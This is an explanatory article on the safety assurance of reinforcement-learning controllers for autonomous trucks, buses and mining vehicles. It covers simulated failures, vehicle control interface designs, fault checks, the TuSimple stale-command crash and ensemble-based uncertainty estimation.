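# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning controllers for autonomous trucks, buses and mining vehicles

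## Heavy vehicles, reinforcement learning and safety cases

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have used it to train controllers that decide when a truck should brake, change lane or enter a junction. Safety assurance means showing that a vehicle under such a controller is acceptably safe for a particular job.

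In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) tested a standard controller for a truck on a simulated motorway. The controller had been trained only among cars moving at 15 to 35 metres per second (54 to 126 km/h), and it drove well in that traffic. When a car was standing still in the truck's lane after an accident, the controller braked too late and hit it. Its training had included no stationary cars, but it still output a decision every second, and nothing in the output marked the situation as new.

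### How an agent learns to drive

The *agent* is the trained decision-maker. At each step it receives the *state*, a description of the situation. In the simulation by Hoel and colleagues, the state holds the positions and speeds of the truck and of every vehicle within 200 metres. The agent then chooses an *action*, here one of ten, such as holding speed while changing to the left lane, or braking hard. The simulator moves the traffic forward by one second and returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. In this simulation, the agent earns up to one point for each second of driving, with the full point at top speed, and loses ten points for a collision, ten for driving too close to another vehicle and one for starting a lane change.

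The agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. With one-second steps, this reduces a reward one minute away to about 55% of its value, and a reward five minutes away to about 5%.

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent does not know these values at first and has to learn them. To be consistent, an action's Q-value should equal the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. When the current estimate differs from this sum, the training algorithm moves it slightly towards the sum. Over many repetitions, the penalty for a crash spreads backwards from the last second before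 impact to the decisions several seconds earlier that made the impact unavoidable. There are too many traffic states to list in a table, so a neural network stores the estimates.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. Here the rule is to take the action with the highest Q-value. The network returns ten Q-values for any input, and one of them is always the largest. For an unfamiliar state the values are extrapolations, but the output does not show how well the state was covered by the agent's *training distribution*, meaning the range and frequency of situations it met in training. This is why the agent gives no warning about the stopped car. Reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the policy directly instead of learning Q-values share this property.

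Training happens mostly in simulation because an untrained truck agent makes many errors and needs a lot of driving experience to learn. *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2020 work, reports about two million training samples for a standard agent, or more than 550 hours of driving at one second per sample. Hoel filled the simulated traffic with slow vehicles ahead of the truck and fast ones behind it, and expects that an agent would take considerably longer to learn the same lessons from real motorway driving, much of which is monotonous. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that some methods need billions of steps. Simulators that run hundreds of thousands of steps a second make this feasible for a small network, but Rowe and colleagues judge it impractical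 for a large network that drives from camera images, even with a fast simulator. They therefore used reinforcement learning only on a small network that receives simplified descriptions of the traffic, and trained the large one to copy it.

Strictly, good results in a simulator show only how well a controller performs in that simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that train or test driving agents in a single simulator, CARLA, and lists transfer to real roads and safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems.

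### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Engineers commonly divide driving decisions into three levels. *Strategic* decisions concern the route. *Tactical* decisions adapt the plan to the traffic, such as whether to change lane or stop at a junction. *Operational* decisions turn the chosen manoeuvre into a detailed path and then into commands for the brakes, engine and steering. For the truck approaching the stopped car, choosing whether to stop behind it or move to another lane is a tactical decision, and setting the brake pressure is an operational one.

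Research on trucks usually places learning at the tactical level. Hoel argues for this because classical control theory already handles low-level control well, whereas nobody can anticipate every traffic situation and code a response to each by hand. Pathare (2026), in *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, found some experimental support for the split by comparing two designs on a simulated three-lane motorway. In one, the agent chose a desired speed, a time gap to the vehicle ahead or a lane change, and a standard car-following formula calculated the acceleration. In the other, the agent controlled speed and lane changes by itself. The first design did better with all three learning algorithms tested. It probably also helps assurance, since engineers can analyse the car-following formula without knowing anything about the agent's network.

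The split is a convention, though, and much current work on cars does not follow it. Rowe and colleagues train an end-to-end model, which takes in camera images and outputs a planned path for the vehicle. A separate safety component can still check that path, but the model never outputs a manoeuvre such as "change left" that a simple rule could accept or reject.

### What sets heavy vehicles apart

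Pathare points out that most studies of automated driving concern passenger cars and that their findings do not apply directly to heavy trucks. The most obvious difference is mass. Caterpillar rates its 793 mining truck at 240 tonnes of payload and 404 tonnes gross, so the truck weighs about two and a half times as much loaded as empty. Filling every seat in a family car adds perhaps a quarter to its weight.

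According to *2.6 Controlling Speed*, part of the Georgia (US) Department of Driver Services' official driver manual, empty trucks need more distance to stop than full ones. Manufacturers design the brakes, tyres and springs of heavy vehicles to work best at full load, and an empty truck has less traction. It is therefore not safe to assume that full load is the worst case for braking, or that an agent able to stop a full truck can stop an empty one.

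Heavy trucks need long distances to stop even when their brakes are in good order. A 2009 rule from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, requires nearly all new truck tractors to stop within 250 feet (76 m) from 60 mph at full load. Air brakes also respond late, because air has to flow through the lines before they engage. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *5.4 Using Air Brakes* says this takes half a second or more and adds about 32 feet (10 m) at 55 mph, although a truck at that speed travels nearly 40 feet in half a second. With a human driver's perception and reaction time added, the total stopping distance exceeds 450 feet. Because of the brake lag, an agent that decides once a second loses about half of its decision interval before a braking command has any effect. In the simulation by Hoel and colleagues, by contrast,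 the hard-braking action simply sets the truck's acceleration to −4 m/s².

A truck with a trailer can also jackknife if its wheels lock under hard braking, with the trailer swinging round towards the tractor. The Georgia manual tells drivers without full antilock brakes to watch the trailer and ease off if it starts to swing, provided they can do so safely. Overusing the brakes on a long descent causes brake fade, in which heat reduces friction until, in the worst case, the brakes can no longer slow the vehicle. The effect of a braking command can therefore depend on how the truck has used its brakes over the previous several minutes, which a state made up of current positions and speeds does not record.

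Braking can injure people on a bus. Passengers stand, or sit without belts, and fall when the bus brakes or turns sharply. In *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard*, Knight, Dodd and colleagues (2022) report that around 70% of injuries occur without the bus hitting anything. They found that almost all the added risk to passengers from automatic emergency braking came from false alarms. By their analysis, full-strength automatic braking would prevent the most deaths if it triggered falsely less than once every 600,000 km.

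That figure matters for learned controllers because many proposals give the agent a *backup policy*, a predefined behaviour such as braking in lane, which takes over when the agent's own decision looks untrustworthy. A needless stop may only delay a truck with nobody close behind, but it is a hazard on a bus with people standing in the aisle. A gentler manoeuvre, however, needs more distance. *Evaluating Safety Envelopes for Bus-VRU Interactions* (Elawad, Murgovski and Kovaceva, 2026) calculates how close an automated bus can get to a vulnerable road user (VRU) before it must act. In one case, at 50 km/h and with room to steer past, the bus needed 17.5 metres if the manoeuvre could be uncomfortable for every standing passenger, and 21.9 metres if it could be uncomfortable for at most three quarters of them.

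Mines are the easiest setting in some ways, because the sites are closed to the public and few general road rules apply. Western Australian regulations still class mine roads as a "principal mining hazard", one with a reasonable potential to kill several people. Under the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), each mine should have its own traffic management plan. An older code that covers driverless machines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), advises mines to separate autonomous fleets from staffed operations where possible. A mine operator can therefore change the site to resemble the conditions the agent was trained in, which a motorway user cannot do. But traffic plans differ between sites, so an agent trained under one mine's rules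 may face unfamiliar conditions at another.

### Ignorance and chance

An agent can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. In the stopped-car example, the agent could have learned to brake if the simulator had included stationary vehicles. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the situation, and more data cannot remove it. When a truck waits at a junction where a building hides the crossing road, more training would teach the agent how likely a car is to emerge, but not whether one is behind the building this time.

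The distinction is useful because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If the uncertainty comes from chance, the agent's estimate of the risk may be quite good, and it can lower that risk by waiting or creeping forward, though this takes longer. But an agent that is uncertain out of ignorance has suspect estimates, including its estimate of the risk, so it should hand over to a backup policy, and the situation should later be added to the training.

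What looks random to an agent depends partly on what its designers let it observe. The states that Hoel and colleagues and Pathare describe include positions and speeds, and Pathare's also include vehicle length and width, but neither includes mass. If such an agent drove a real truck whose load changed from trip to trip, the truck's stopping distance would appear to vary at random. More training with the same inputs would not fix that, but a load sensor might.

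Even good estimates of both uncertainties do not settle whether the agent is safe. Hoel leaves open whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety at all, and assumes throughout the thesis that a separate layer monitors the agent's decisions. Such a layer is a *runtime safety check*, a simpler component that can block or replace the agent's action while the vehicle is moving.

### What a safety case asks for

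A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for instance that a certain truck will hit stationary vehicles no more often than an agreed rate when driving on a certain motorway in dry weather at up to 80 km/h. The claim has no definite meaning without an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers design an automated vehicle. The evidence might be track tests with dummy cars, brake measurements on loaded and empty trucks, and simulation logs. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and is written down so that sceptical readers can find its weaknesses. It has to explain why the dummy cars resemble the vehicles the truck will meet, why the tests cover the worst load, and what happens if the sensors detect the obstacle late.

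A high average reward is at best one weak piece of evidence that a controller is safe, because rare crashes barely lower it. In the scoring used by Hoel and colleagues, an episode lasts 100 seconds and the truck earns up to one point a second, so a flawless run at top speed scores 100. A run that ends in a crash halfway through scores 40, which is 50 points for driving minus a ten-point penalty. If one run in a thousand ends this way and the rest are flawless, the average is still 99.94, but the truck crashes about once in every 28 hours of driving.

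Raising the penalty for crashes can disrupt training, because Hoel warns that rewards of very different sizes cause numerical problems. The penalty would also still be combined with other terms in a single number. In one version of Pathare's reward, collisions, electricity and the driver's wages are all added together as costs. That is a reasonable way to describe a haulage business, but the total can improve through savings on electricity while the collision rate gets worse, so anyone assessing safety needs the collisions counted separately.

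The more serious problem is that the average reward reflects only the situations in the test episodes. Hoel and colleagues generated these in the same way as their training episodes, which is normal practice and a fair way to measure learning. By that measure the standard agent did well and beat the simulator's built-in driver model, but none of the episodes contained a stationary car. However high the reward, a claim about a real motorway also needs an argument that the tests cover the situations that will occur there, or that something else will catch the cases they miss.

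Many automated heavy vehicles in service have no known connection with reinforcement learning. Pathare describes current automation of heavy vehicles as largely limited to well-defined environments in which conservative, rule-based strategies dominate. Rowe and colleagues report that imitation of human driving logs is the dominant training method for end-to-end driving models. A long accident-free record from such a fleet is evidence about the sensors, brakes, site rules and fallback stops that a learned controller would also depend on, but it bears only indirectly on whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning would make good decisions on the same road.

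## Design documents: how a learned decision reaches the brakes and steering

An agent's decision, such as to change lane, reaches the brakes and steering through the *vehicle control interface*, the hardware and software that turns decisions into actuator commands and returns sensor and vehicle-state signals. Faults in this interface can make a good decision dangerous, for example by delivering it late or by sending the brakes two contradictory commands. Engineers can look for many of these faults in design documents before the vehicle exists.

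### From tentative decision to actuator signal

Volvo describes one route from a learned decision to a vehicle's actuators in the patent application *Managing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022; EP 4086813 A1 and US 2022/0374705). The arrangement has a memory, a vehicle control interface, and processing circuitry that runs the agent and two uncertainty estimators, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty. The interface sends wired or wireless signals to the actuators, directly or through intermediary components, and can receive sensor signals about the surroundings and the vehicle's internal condition.

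Suppose a truck is catching up with a slower vehicle. The agent proposes one or more *tentative decisions*, which the truck has not yet carried out. The estimators calculate two kinds of uncertainty for each decision, using formulas from the junction experiments. The interface then executes a decision only if its uncertainty is below fixed thresholds. Designers can apply this rule to one kind of uncertainty or both.

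The application includes a table of made-up values that shows how the rule works. Volvo uses the table to pick situations for extra training, but the test is the same. In one state, the options are to move right, remain or move left. The example thresholds are 4.0 for the aleatoric value and 1.0 for the epistemic value. Moving left scores 44 and 2.2, so it fails both tests. Remaining scores 1.5 and 0.2, so it passes. If the agent ranks moving left first and remaining second, the interface rejects the first proposal and executes the second.

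The interface stops at the first proposal that passes. This saves computation, but the interface may miss a later proposal with much lower uncertainty. If every proposal fails, the interface uses a backup decision. For an uncertain overtaking manoeuvre, the backup can be to stay behind the slow vehicle.

Staying behind is an easy backup because the truck only has to continue what it was doing, but junctions are harder. In the simulations that the application reports, the backup policy stops the truck if it can do so before the junction with braking limited to 3 m/s². Otherwise, it follows the agent's recommendation, because a truck stopped in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions. At that braking limit, a truck travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it is any closer to the junction, the agent's uncertain decision goes to the actuators even though it was rejected.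 The inventors call this a simple policy and expect a real vehicle to have a more advanced one.

The thresholds can also become wrong without anyone noticing, because they limit the variance of predicted returns, which depends on the size of the rewards used in training. If engineers halve every reward and penalty and retrain the agent, the variances should fall to roughly a quarter. Another option in the table has an aleatoric value of 10.1 and fails the threshold of 4.0. After the change, its value would be about 2.5 and it would pass, although the traffic would be as risky as before. A design review can prevent this by requiring the interface to reject any combination of agent and thresholds that engineers have not approved together.

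Volvo may not have built such a truck, since companies file patents on many ideas they never use. By May 2026 a US examiner had issued a final rejection of a related application, Volvo Autonomous Solutions' *Tactical Decision-Making Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. The ground was obviousness. Examiners assess whether an invention is new and non-obvious, not whether it is safe, so neither a patent nor a rejection is evidence about safety.

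### Many kinds of vehicle, and a controller that may be elsewhere

Volvo's patent application covers any road vehicle or vehicle combination, including trucks, buses, construction equipment and mining equipment, in public or non-public traffic. Each type of vehicle adds its own hazards. Nilsson (2017), in *Traffic Situation Management for Driving Automation of Articulated Heavy Road Transports*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by Volvo, describes two for trucks with trailers. In a slow, tight turn the trailer follows a different path from the tractor, and in a severe lane change the rearmost trailer can swing more than the tractor does. A steering command that keeps the tractor in its lane may therefore put the trailer into the next one. On a bus, a backup decision that brakes hard is itself a hazard. Construction and mining machines have further actuators, such as the one that raises a dump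 truck's body. Driving off with the body up can overturn the truck or bring down a power line, so the interface must check the body's position before it releases a command to drive.

The application also allows part or all of the arrangement to be outside the vehicle, in a stationary or mobile controller with a wireless link. A computer in a building has more room and power than one in a cab, which is useful for running the example agent's ten neural networks. But sensor data then have to travel to the controller, and the command has to travel back. During a one-second delay, a truck covers 25 metres at 90 km/h and less than three metres at 10 km/h.

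Carlsson and Nilsson (2014) addressed a similar problem in a master's thesis on controlling a full-size truck remotely. They followed ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Their most stringent requirements were that the truck must not exceed 10 km/h and that its interface must follow the set-point it receives. The speed limit makes the rest of the safety argument much easier, because a truck moving that slowly can stop almost at once if it loses its link, whereas a truck at motorway speed cannot.

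If the backup policy runs on the same remote computer as the agent, the truck loses both when the link fails. At least a basic stopping function therefore has to be on board, with its own access to the brakes and enough sensor data to avoid stopping somewhere dangerous. If one controller serves a whole mine fleet, a single fault could stop or misdirect every truck at once. The vehicle also needs to verify that a command comes from its own controller. None of the fifteen claims in Volvo's application covers the age of a command or the loss of the link, so a manufacturer that used the design would have to add protections for both.

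### Volvo's split between traffic and motion

Nilsson describes Volvo's reference architecture, which arranges a vehicle's functions in layers according to how far ahead they plan. The top layers plan weekly transport assignments and routes of up to about 100 km. *Traffic situation management* covers up to the next 10 seconds and handles tactical choices such as overtaking, which is where an agent would fit. *Vehicle motion management* covers up to the next second and coordinates the actuators. A layer below it manages individual devices.

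The agent therefore never sets a brake pressure. In another Volvo design, the European Patent Office's *Wheel Slip Based Vehicle Motion Management for Heavy Duty Vehicles* (2021), the control unit receives profiles of the desired acceleration and curvature over time and calculates the forces needed. A decision to change to the left lane has to be converted into these two profiles before it reaches the motion layer.

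This split allows the motion layer to account for the limits of the tyres. Nilsson explains that a tyre has less sideways grip when braking hard, and less grip for braking when cornering hard. A truck might be able to follow a certain curve or brake at a certain rate, but not both at once. An agent trained in a simulator with simplified physics may never have encountered this limit. Volvo's *Control-Envelope Based Vehicle Motion Management* (2024) adds a check that predicts the vehicle's next state, including the prediction's uncertainty, and compares it with an envelope of permitted states. If the probability of leaving the envelope exceeds a threshold, the system limits what the vehicle can do. This check works the same way whether the request came from a neural network or a human driver.

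A more recent application, *Method and Computer System for Multi-Level Control of Motion Actuators* (2025), applies the same principle to a reinforcement-learning agent. Its design is close to the one that Pathare found performed best. The agent picks one of eight actions each second, and a car-following formula recalculates the acceleration every tenth of a second. If the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the formula responds without waiting for the agent. The agent also cannot request a violent swerve, because none of the eight actions allows it.

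Lane changes are the exception, because in the simulation they take four seconds, during which the agent makes no new decision. A truck at its top speed of 25 m/s travels 100 metres in that time. If a car moves into the target lane one second after the start, the decision is out of date, but the truck continues to carry it out. A real truck would need a way to abort the lane change. Nilsson's thesis includes one for motorways, but it covers only aborts that do not require an emergency swerve.

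### Toyota's interface for other companies' driving systems

In September 2025, Toyota began selling the e-Palette, a battery-electric shuttle bus that holds 17 people, 12 of them standing (Toyota, 2025). Other companies can supply its automated driving system as a kit of computers, software and sensors that fits Toyota's vehicle control interface. The model on sale supports Level 2 automation, in which a human driver supervises throughout. Toyota aims to launch Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within their operational design domain, in fiscal year 2027.

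The announcement mentions redundant systems but gives no details. Toyota's *Vehicle platform, vehicle control interface box, and autonomous driving system*, a patent based on a 2021 Japanese filing, describes a similar design more fully, although the e-Palette may differ. In the patent's design, the driving kit sits on the roof and plans the journey. It sends each type of command in a defined message format to an interface box, which converts the command into an instruction for the braking, steering or powertrain system and passes it on through a central manager. Vehicle-status signals return by the same route, and the kit uses them in its next plan.

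The vehicle has two interface boxes, each with its own processor and connection to the driving kit. Both handle functions such as braking and steering, so if one fails, the vehicle can still turn or stop through the other. Makers of driverless trucks use the same approach. Volvo's VNL Autonomous, a long-distance tractor unveiled in 2024, has duplicate braking, steering, computing and power systems. Duplication protects against a broken part but not against a wrong command, because both channels will carry it out.

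Splitting the work between companies creates a hazard that a single manufacturer can more easily avoid. The kit supplier may train an agent on a model of how the bus brakes, and Toyota may later revise the brake software. Every message would still have the correct format, but the bus would respond differently from the model used in training. A supplier's update to the driving system can cause the same problem, and Toyota planned to allow such updates over the air for its earlier e-Palette Concept. The two companies therefore need to agree on response times and braking rates as well as message formats, and to repeat their tests when either changes something.

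### Standards for trucks and mines

Heavy vehicles may soon have a common interface for automated driving. ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles* (ISO/DIS 25135, 2026) defines how an automated driving system requests motion from trucks and buses, with or without trailers. The vehicle sends back its status and capabilities. The driving system remains responsible for the *swept path*, the area that the truck and its trailers pass over, so the vehicle's motion layer will not necessarily correct a turn that sends the last trailer over a kerb.

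The ISO (2026) draft assumes that vehicles have redundancy, but it covers only normal operation and leaves redundancy and safety-related functions out of scope. A manufacturer that complied with every clause would still have to show separately what happens when a message is late or a sensor fails. In a safety case, compliance would be evidence of little more than that the two sides interpret each other's messages correctly.

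In mining, ISO 23725 applies at a higher level. It standardises the messages between the fleet management system, which assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, and the autonomous system, which drives them there, so that a mine can buy the two from different suppliers. These messages do not include brake or steering commands, but errors at this level can still be dangerous. If a supervisor closes a haul road after a rockfall and the message gets lost, a truck may drive towards the rocks even though its brakes, steering and interface all work correctly.

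### Faults and their checks

The table lists six ways the exchange between a driving system and a vehicle can go wrong. The checks are ordinary engineering practice and do not depend on the agent's training method.

| Fault | Example | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale command | A steering request from before a restart reaches the actuator | Timestamp: compare the time of creation with the time now | Discard it; stop if no fresh command follows |
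| Missing command | The wireless link drops while the truck is braking | Heartbeat: expect a message at fixed intervals | Start a stop that needs only on-board equipment |
| Out-of-range command | A steering angle suited to a car park arrives at motorway speed | Limits on size and rate of change, stricter at higher speeds | Reject the command or reduce it to the limit |
| Conflicting commands | The agent requests acceleration while the emergency system requests braking | Arbitration: a fixed order of priority | Execute one and notify the source of the other |
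| Infeasible command | The agent requests more braking than an empty truck can achieve on a wet road | Capability report: the vehicle sends its current limits | Plan again within those limits |
| Wrong vehicle-state feedback | The wheels lock and the speed reading falls to zero while the truck slides | Comparison with an independent sensor | Treat the speed as unknown and stop cautiously |

A heartbeat cannot replace a timestamp, because a program may freeze while its communication hardware keeps repeating the last message. The heartbeat then looks healthy while the command gets older. The timestamp must also record when the driving system made the decision. If an intermediate computer puts a new time on each message it forwards, an old command will look fresh.

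Limits have to depend on speed. On a curve with a radius of 100 metres, a truck experiences a sideways acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² at 30 km/h and 8.4 m/s² at 65 mph (105 km/h), which is more than enough to roll a loaded truck. Toyota's patent includes a speed-dependent limit on how quickly the front wheels may turn. Autoware.Auto's *vehicle interface high level design*, part of an open-source driving project, recommends that the interface block abrupt braking, throttle and steering, as well as shifting into park while the vehicle is moving. Blocking abrupt braking needs care because it could also block an emergency stop. Reducing a steering command to the limit can also be unsafe, because the truck then follows a wider curve than the one the driving system checked for obstacles.

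After a conflict between commands is resolved, the driving system must receive the result, or it will plan its next move as if the vehicle had followed its command. Much of Toyota's patent concerns a small example of this. When someone in the vehicle presses the start/stop button while the driving system is controlling the power, the interface sends a signal so that the driving system can distinguish a human action from a malfunction. *Vehicle and Vehicle Control Interface* (2023) provides a comparable signal for when a driver presses the accelerator.

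A capability report from the motion layer helps only if the agent, or a rule above it, uses the report. An agent may have trained on a truck that always brakes at 4 m/s², which stops it from 25 m/s in 78 metres. If hot brakes or a slippery road reduce this to 2.5 m/s², the truck needs 125 metres. An agent with no input for the available deceleration will still start braking at the distance that worked in training. Designers can add this input to the agent's state and vary it in training, or put a rule above the agent that lowers the permitted speed when braking weakens.

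Wrong feedback is perhaps the most troublesome fault for a learned controller. Toyota's design can calculate the vehicle's speed from the rotation of its wheels. If all the wheels lock on ice, the calculated speed is zero, as it would be for a parked vehicle. This state may closely resemble states from the agent's training, so the uncertainty estimate could stay low while the truck slides. Comparing the calculated speed with data from satellite positioning or an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation directly, could reveal the error, and the driving kit in Toyota's patent includes both. A second wheel-speed sensor would not help, because it would give the same wrong reading.

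### The TuSimple crash

A crash in Arizona shows how one missing check can let an outdated command reach the steering. On 6 April 2022, a truck operated by TuSimple, a US developer of driverless trucks, suddenly veered left on Interstate 10 near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. The Wall Street Journal reported that August, citing an internal company report, that someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it. The truck then carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have deleted. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 2.7 miles (4.4 km) in that time, so the command was meant for a stretch of road far behind it.

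TuSimple blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this was misleading and that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. Their objection seems right, because people will sometimes restart a computer incorrectly, and a design that lets this mistake cause a swerve at motorway speed is faulty.

A timestamp check immediately before the steering actuator would have stopped the command. A steering request that the system renews ten times a second might expire after a few tenths of a second, while a tactical decision that the agent renews once a second needs to last somewhat longer. Even a five-second limit would have rejected this command, which was 150 seconds old.

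The other checks look weaker in this case. A heartbeat would probably have missed the fault, because the driving system was running and sending messages. Duplicate steering motors would both have turned left. A limit on steering at high speed would have made the swerve gentler and might have given the people in the cab time to react, but if they hadn't, the truck would still have reached the barrier. A rule that the system must restart completely and clear old commands from its memory before anyone can engage it would also have worked. However, that rule protects only against faults at start-up, while a timestamp also catches a command that gets stuck in a queue halfway through a journey.

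No report linked the crash to reinforcement learning, but it exposes a gap in Volvo's uncertainty rule. The estimators evaluate a decision together with the state in which the agent made it. A left turn can be familiar and low-risk in that state, pass both thresholds, and then stay in memory while the truck drives on. Once the situation has changed, the approval is no longer valid. An interface that uses uncertainty estimates therefore has to record which state each estimate belongs to and discard the two together.

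### Good commands and good decisions

An engineer can check a design against each row of the table. For stale commands, this means tracing every route to the steering actuator, including the ones for maintenance and remote control, and confirming that each passes through a timestamp check, since a stale command could reach the actuator by any route that bypasses it. The engineer also has to establish what steers the truck when it rejects an old command and receives no new one. This work can show that a particular failure path is covered on every journey the vehicle will make, including ones that were never simulated, provided that the builders follow the design and the list of faults is complete.

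The six checks do not test whether the agent chose well. They would have passed the commands that led the truck into the stationary car in the simulation by Hoel and colleagues, because those commands were recent, arrived on time, stayed within limits, conflicted with nothing and were easy for the truck to carry out, and the speed readings were correct. Of the protections in Volvo's design, only the uncertainty thresholds respond to a situation because it is unfamiliar, and they work only if the uncertainty estimate rises when the stationary car comes into view. The drawings show where the estimate is sent, but finding out how it changes requires testing a trained agent on a road with a stopped car.

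## Simulated highways: a truck agent that recognises unfamiliar traffic

The uncertainty thresholds in Volvo's design protect a truck only if the uncertainty estimate rises when something unfamiliar comes into view. Hoel and colleagues tested this in simulation in 2020. They trained a second agent in the same traffic as the standard agent that hit the stopped car, with the same actions and rewards, and this one braked in time. It used an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately for the same task, and measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed.

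### Ten networks with fixed random parts

Training several networks is not enough by itself, because they may all generalise to new states in the same way. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the extreme case of an agent that has never received a reward. Every network may then learn to predict zero everywhere, so the networks agree perfectly even about states the agent has never visited.

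Their remedy is to add a fixed random part, a *randomized prior function*, to each network. In the truck agent, network *k* estimates the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* as

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Both f and p are neural networks that start with random weights. Training adjusts only f. The factor β sets how much p counts. Hoel and colleagues used ten such pairs and set β to 50.

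Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose the correct value of an action in ordinary traffic is 90. The fixed part contributes 12 in one network and −7 in another, so training pushes the trainable parts to 78 and 97, and both sums come to 90. Then a stopped car appears, and the fixed parts change to 20 and −15. The trainable parts have had no practice in cancelling these values and come out at, say, 75 and 99. The sums are now 95 and 84. Training with stopped cars would bring them back together, which is why the gap indicates ignorance and not chance. (Quantile methods, which learn the spread of possible returns, deal with chance.)

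Osband and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the exact Bayesian uncertainty for linear models with normally distributed noise. The proof does not extend to neural networks. In a truck agent, the trainable parts of the networks might happen to cancel the fixed parts in a state the agent has never encountered, and the networks would then agree without any training data to support their estimates.

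### Training and the decision rule

At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of the ten networks at random. Throughout the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest value according to that network. If the network overestimates the value of a manoeuvre that the agent has rarely tried, the agent will try it, and the outcome will correct the estimate.

Each second of driving produces one piece of experience. The program adds it to each network's memory with a probability of 0.5, so the networks learn from partly different data. Each network then adjusts its trainable part using 32 pieces drawn at random from its memory. It uses its own estimate for the next state, not the ensemble's average, so when the networks disagree about a state several seconds ahead, they also disagree about the decisions that lead to it. Training for five million steps took 72 hours on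 a desktop computer, compared with 36 hours for the standard agent.

After training, all ten networks rate every action. The agent's measure of uncertainty is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The agent discards every action whose coefficient is above 0.02 and takes the remaining action with the highest mean. If no actions remain, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

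Here is an invented case with five networks and three actions:

| Action | Q-values | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | 97, 91, 96, 90, 96 | 94 | 2.9 | 0.031 | Rejected |
| Hold speed | 92, 90, 89, 91, 88 | 90 | 1.4 | 0.016 | Passes |
| Brake gently | 87, 88, 86, 87, 87 | 87 | 0.6 | 0.007 | Passes |

Changing left has the highest mean, but the networks' estimates for it vary by more than the threshold allows. The agent therefore holds its speed, which has the highest mean of the actions within the threshold. The estimates vary least for gentle braking, but its mean is lower.

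The values in the table are realistic in size. With a reward of one point per second and a discount factor of 0.99, perfect driving that never ends adds up to 100 points. Hoel and colleagues left the final step of each collision-free episode out of the stored training experience so that the agent would learn as if the episode never ended. In good traffic, where values are close to 100, the threshold of 0.02 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points.

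### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

The simulated road was one-way with three lanes. The truck and trailer were 16 metres long and shared the road with 25 cars, which could overtake on either side and did not make room for the truck to change lane. Hoel and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points and ran 100 test episodes after every 50,000 steps.

In this familiar traffic, both agents soon learned to finish all test episodes without a collision, although the standard agent had occasional collisions later in training. The ensemble agent earned slightly higher returns and varied less. After about four million steps, the coefficient for its chosen actions settled at around 0.01 with little spread, which is why the threshold is 0.02.

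The agent tested on unfamiliar cases had trained for five million steps on a one-way road, where it had never met an oncoming vehicle. In various situations with one, the coefficient was always above 0.2, ten times the threshold. That is a clear warning, but braking in lane does not move a truck out of an oncoming car's path.

In the stopped-car test, the truck was in the right-hand lane at 25 m/s, with the car 300 metres ahead and slower vehicles blocking the centre lane. After four seconds the car came within the 200-metre sensor range. The coefficient immediately rose above the threshold and the truck braked hard. At a distance, the ensemble agent had given its highest Q-value to holding its speed, and it too would have crashed if it had continued to do so. It was no better than the standard agent at handling a stationary car, and avoided the crash only because of the threshold.

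In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s (198 km/h) while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The standard agent pulled out, and the car could not brake fast enough. The ensemble agent also rated the lane change highest, but with a coefficient above 0.025. It instead braked gently in its lane, which had a coefficient of about 0.015, and changed lane once the car had passed.

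### Weak points in the test

The threshold left little room for error in the case of the speeding car. At 0.03 instead of 0.02, the truck might well have pulled out, and at 0.01 it would have rejected even gentle braking. The right value also depends on β, because larger fixed parts produce larger disagreements. Hoel and colleagues chose β and the other settings by informal search. They suggest that a more advanced safety function could receive a graded measure of confidence instead of a yes or no.

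The unfamiliar cases were few and hand-picked. Stopped cars, oncoming cars and a car at 55 m/s (198 km/h) are all far outside the training conditions, in which traffic moved in one direction at 15 to 35 m/s. The cases give little evidence of how the agent would handle milder novelties, such as a car at 10 m/s or a motorcycle between lanes. Wider comparisons of ensembles with other methods are needed to measure how often the networks agree but are wrong.

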